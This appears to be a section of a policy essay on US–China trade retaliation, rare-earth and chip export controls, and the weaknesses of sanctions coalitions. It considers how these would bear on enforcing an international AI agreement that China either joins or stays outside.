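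China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and factory machinery. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Shipments fell sharply, and within weeks carmakers in several countries had to stop some production lines. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

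The United States then made concessions on technology as well as tariffs. In May it had stopped sales of chip-design software to China, partly to force the release of rare earths, and it lifted that ban in July as part of a deal. The same month it reversed an April ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 sales were part of the deal on rare-earth magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, so rare earths may not have been the only reason.

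A second round followed that autumn. On September 29 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, closing an easy way to evade them. On October 9 China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have required a Chinese licence even for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of the value. The two presidents met in South Korea on October 30, and each side suspended its new rule for a year. The two countries have since extended their wider trade truce to January 10, 2027, according to Ng.

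The episode is the best evidence that China can make the United States withdraw a technology sanction. The United States is trying to reduce that power. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and to guarantee it a minimum price. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and MP Materials was one of the ten firms on which China imposed export controls in June 2026.

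The risk of retaliation weakens a threat to impose sanctions. Suppose that sanctioning a Chinese laboratory is worth $10 billion to the United States, mainly because it discourages later thefts, and costs American companies $2 billion in lost business. If retaliation would cost another $40 billion, the sanctions are worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below 20%.

A Chinese government that makes the same calculation will doubt the threat. The United States could threaten a larger loss to compensate, but a harsher threat is even less believable because it invites harsher retaliation. When Obama threatened sanctions before the 2015 pledge, none of China's three lists existed.

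### Why coalitions leak

The United States could spread the cost of retaliation by acting with other governments, but not through the Security Council, where China could veto any sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions.

A voluntary coalition has a different problem, which is that a single hold-out can remove most of the penalty and profit from it. Suppose Tarvia sells $500 million of coal a year to each of its two neighbours. If both stop buying for five years, Tarvia loses $5 billion. If only one stops, the other can buy the spare coal at a 30% discount, and Tarvia loses $150 million a year, or $750 million in all. The hold-out has reduced the penalty by 85% and saved itself $150 million a year.

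Something similar happened after Western countries stopped buying most Russian oil in 2022. India, which had bought very little of it before, soon got more than a third of its crude from Russia at a discount. When a coalition refuses to sell goods, middlemen profit by reselling them. At the 87% mark-up that Russia paid China for restricted goods, a trader who resold 1,000 H100s would make about $27 million before expenses. A more effective embargo raises the mark-up, which gives traders more reason to evade it.

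China is much harder to isolate than Russia. Its exports to the United States fell by about 20% in 2025, yet its total exports rose by about 5%. Some of the goods probably reached America through other countries, but most of the growth came from selling more elsewhere.

Countries that host data centres also lose when Chinese customers cannot rent them. After the November rule, Asian data centres started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had been $7.72 an hour at the end of October and fell by 7% within weeks, though other things may have contributed. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's extra licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries exempt qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The host governments could fairly suspect that the rule serves American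 business as well as security.

China can also punish one member of a coalition at a time. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production abroad. China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in Chinese factories, and several carmakers ran short of them. The Dutch government suspended its intervention in November.

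In the dataset by Morgan and colleagues, joint sanctions succeeded more often than those of a single government. The difference may partly reflect which targets governments can agree on, since a coalition forms more easily against a weak or unpopular state. Some earlier statistics had shown the opposite. Drezner examined why in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) and concluded that loose coalitions often failed because members went back on their promises. Coalitions backed by an international organisation held together better.

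Political scientist Bryan Early found in *Busted Sanctions* (2015) that American allies have often done the most to undermine American sanctions through trade. Their merchants have the connections to profit from this trade, and their governments expect Washington to forgive them. Dubai's long role in supplying Iran is one example.

A chip embargo needs far fewer partners than a trade embargo. One Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, one Taiwanese company makes most of the leading AI chips, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of the fast memory. Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting chipmaking tools in 2023. ABC News reports that some senators want to compel both countries to match the American rules more closely. Even a perfect embargo would leave China with the chips it already has.

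### China outside an agreement and inside it

If China stayed outside an AI agreement, the members would face all these difficulties at once. China would be both the state most able to use a stolen model on a large scale and the hardest to punish. Sanctions could slow its companies' work on later models, and narrow penalties on a laboratory might deter managers who hope to sell abroad. But sanctions would probably not deter China's intelligence services from stealing a model that its leaders thought vital.

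MIRI's draft assumes the opposite case, in which the United States and China lead the agreement together and enforce it against smaller states. As a member, China would have accepted the rules, so a breach could justify countermeasures that would be unlawful against an outsider. China could still retaliate, so the other members would have to rely mainly on inspections and on China's own wish to preserve the agreement.

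China's help would matter more than almost any other country's in sanctioning a state like Tarvia. China buys from many of the most isolated governments, shares a border with North Korea and is the most likely alternative source of AI chips. Despite earlier American pressure, North Korea's recorded exports collapsed only after China backed the UN trade bans of 2016 and 2017.

Such help can fade. China later vetoed tighter limits on North Korea's oil and took no visible action against North Korean money launderers. It may enforce an AI agreement well while it fears the same danger as the other members, but less well once its relations with Washington worsen. It does have reason to fear theft by its neighbours, since they could use a stolen model to attack Chinese banks and power stations as easily as American ones.

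Joint enforcement would need changes on both sides. China objects to sanctions that one country imposes on another's companies, and in November its foreign ministry called the American chip rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" (*US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026)). Rules China adopted in 2021 let its Commerce Ministry order Chinese companies not to obey foreign laws that restrict their trade with third countries. Secondary sanctions on a Chinese bank that handled Tarvia's payments could trigger such an order, so the coalition would do better to have China forbid those payments under Chinese law.

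The United States would have to choose between offering China the best AI chips as a reward for joining and withholding them to preserve its lead. The draft would let members buy AI chips for monitored data centres, but American policy is to keep the best ones from China.

The two governments are still far from such a bargain. The most concrete result on AI Bessent described after Shenzhen was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Meanwhile, China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures if the United States kept the chip rule (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

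Sanctions over distillation might therefore drive away the partner that an agreement most needs, a risk that the $40 billion example leaves out. This is a reason to keep them narrow and to tell Beijing in advance that a theft of weights would bring a much stronger response. Governments would not have to ignore every offence, though, since the Shenzhen meeting went ahead on the day the chip rule took effect.
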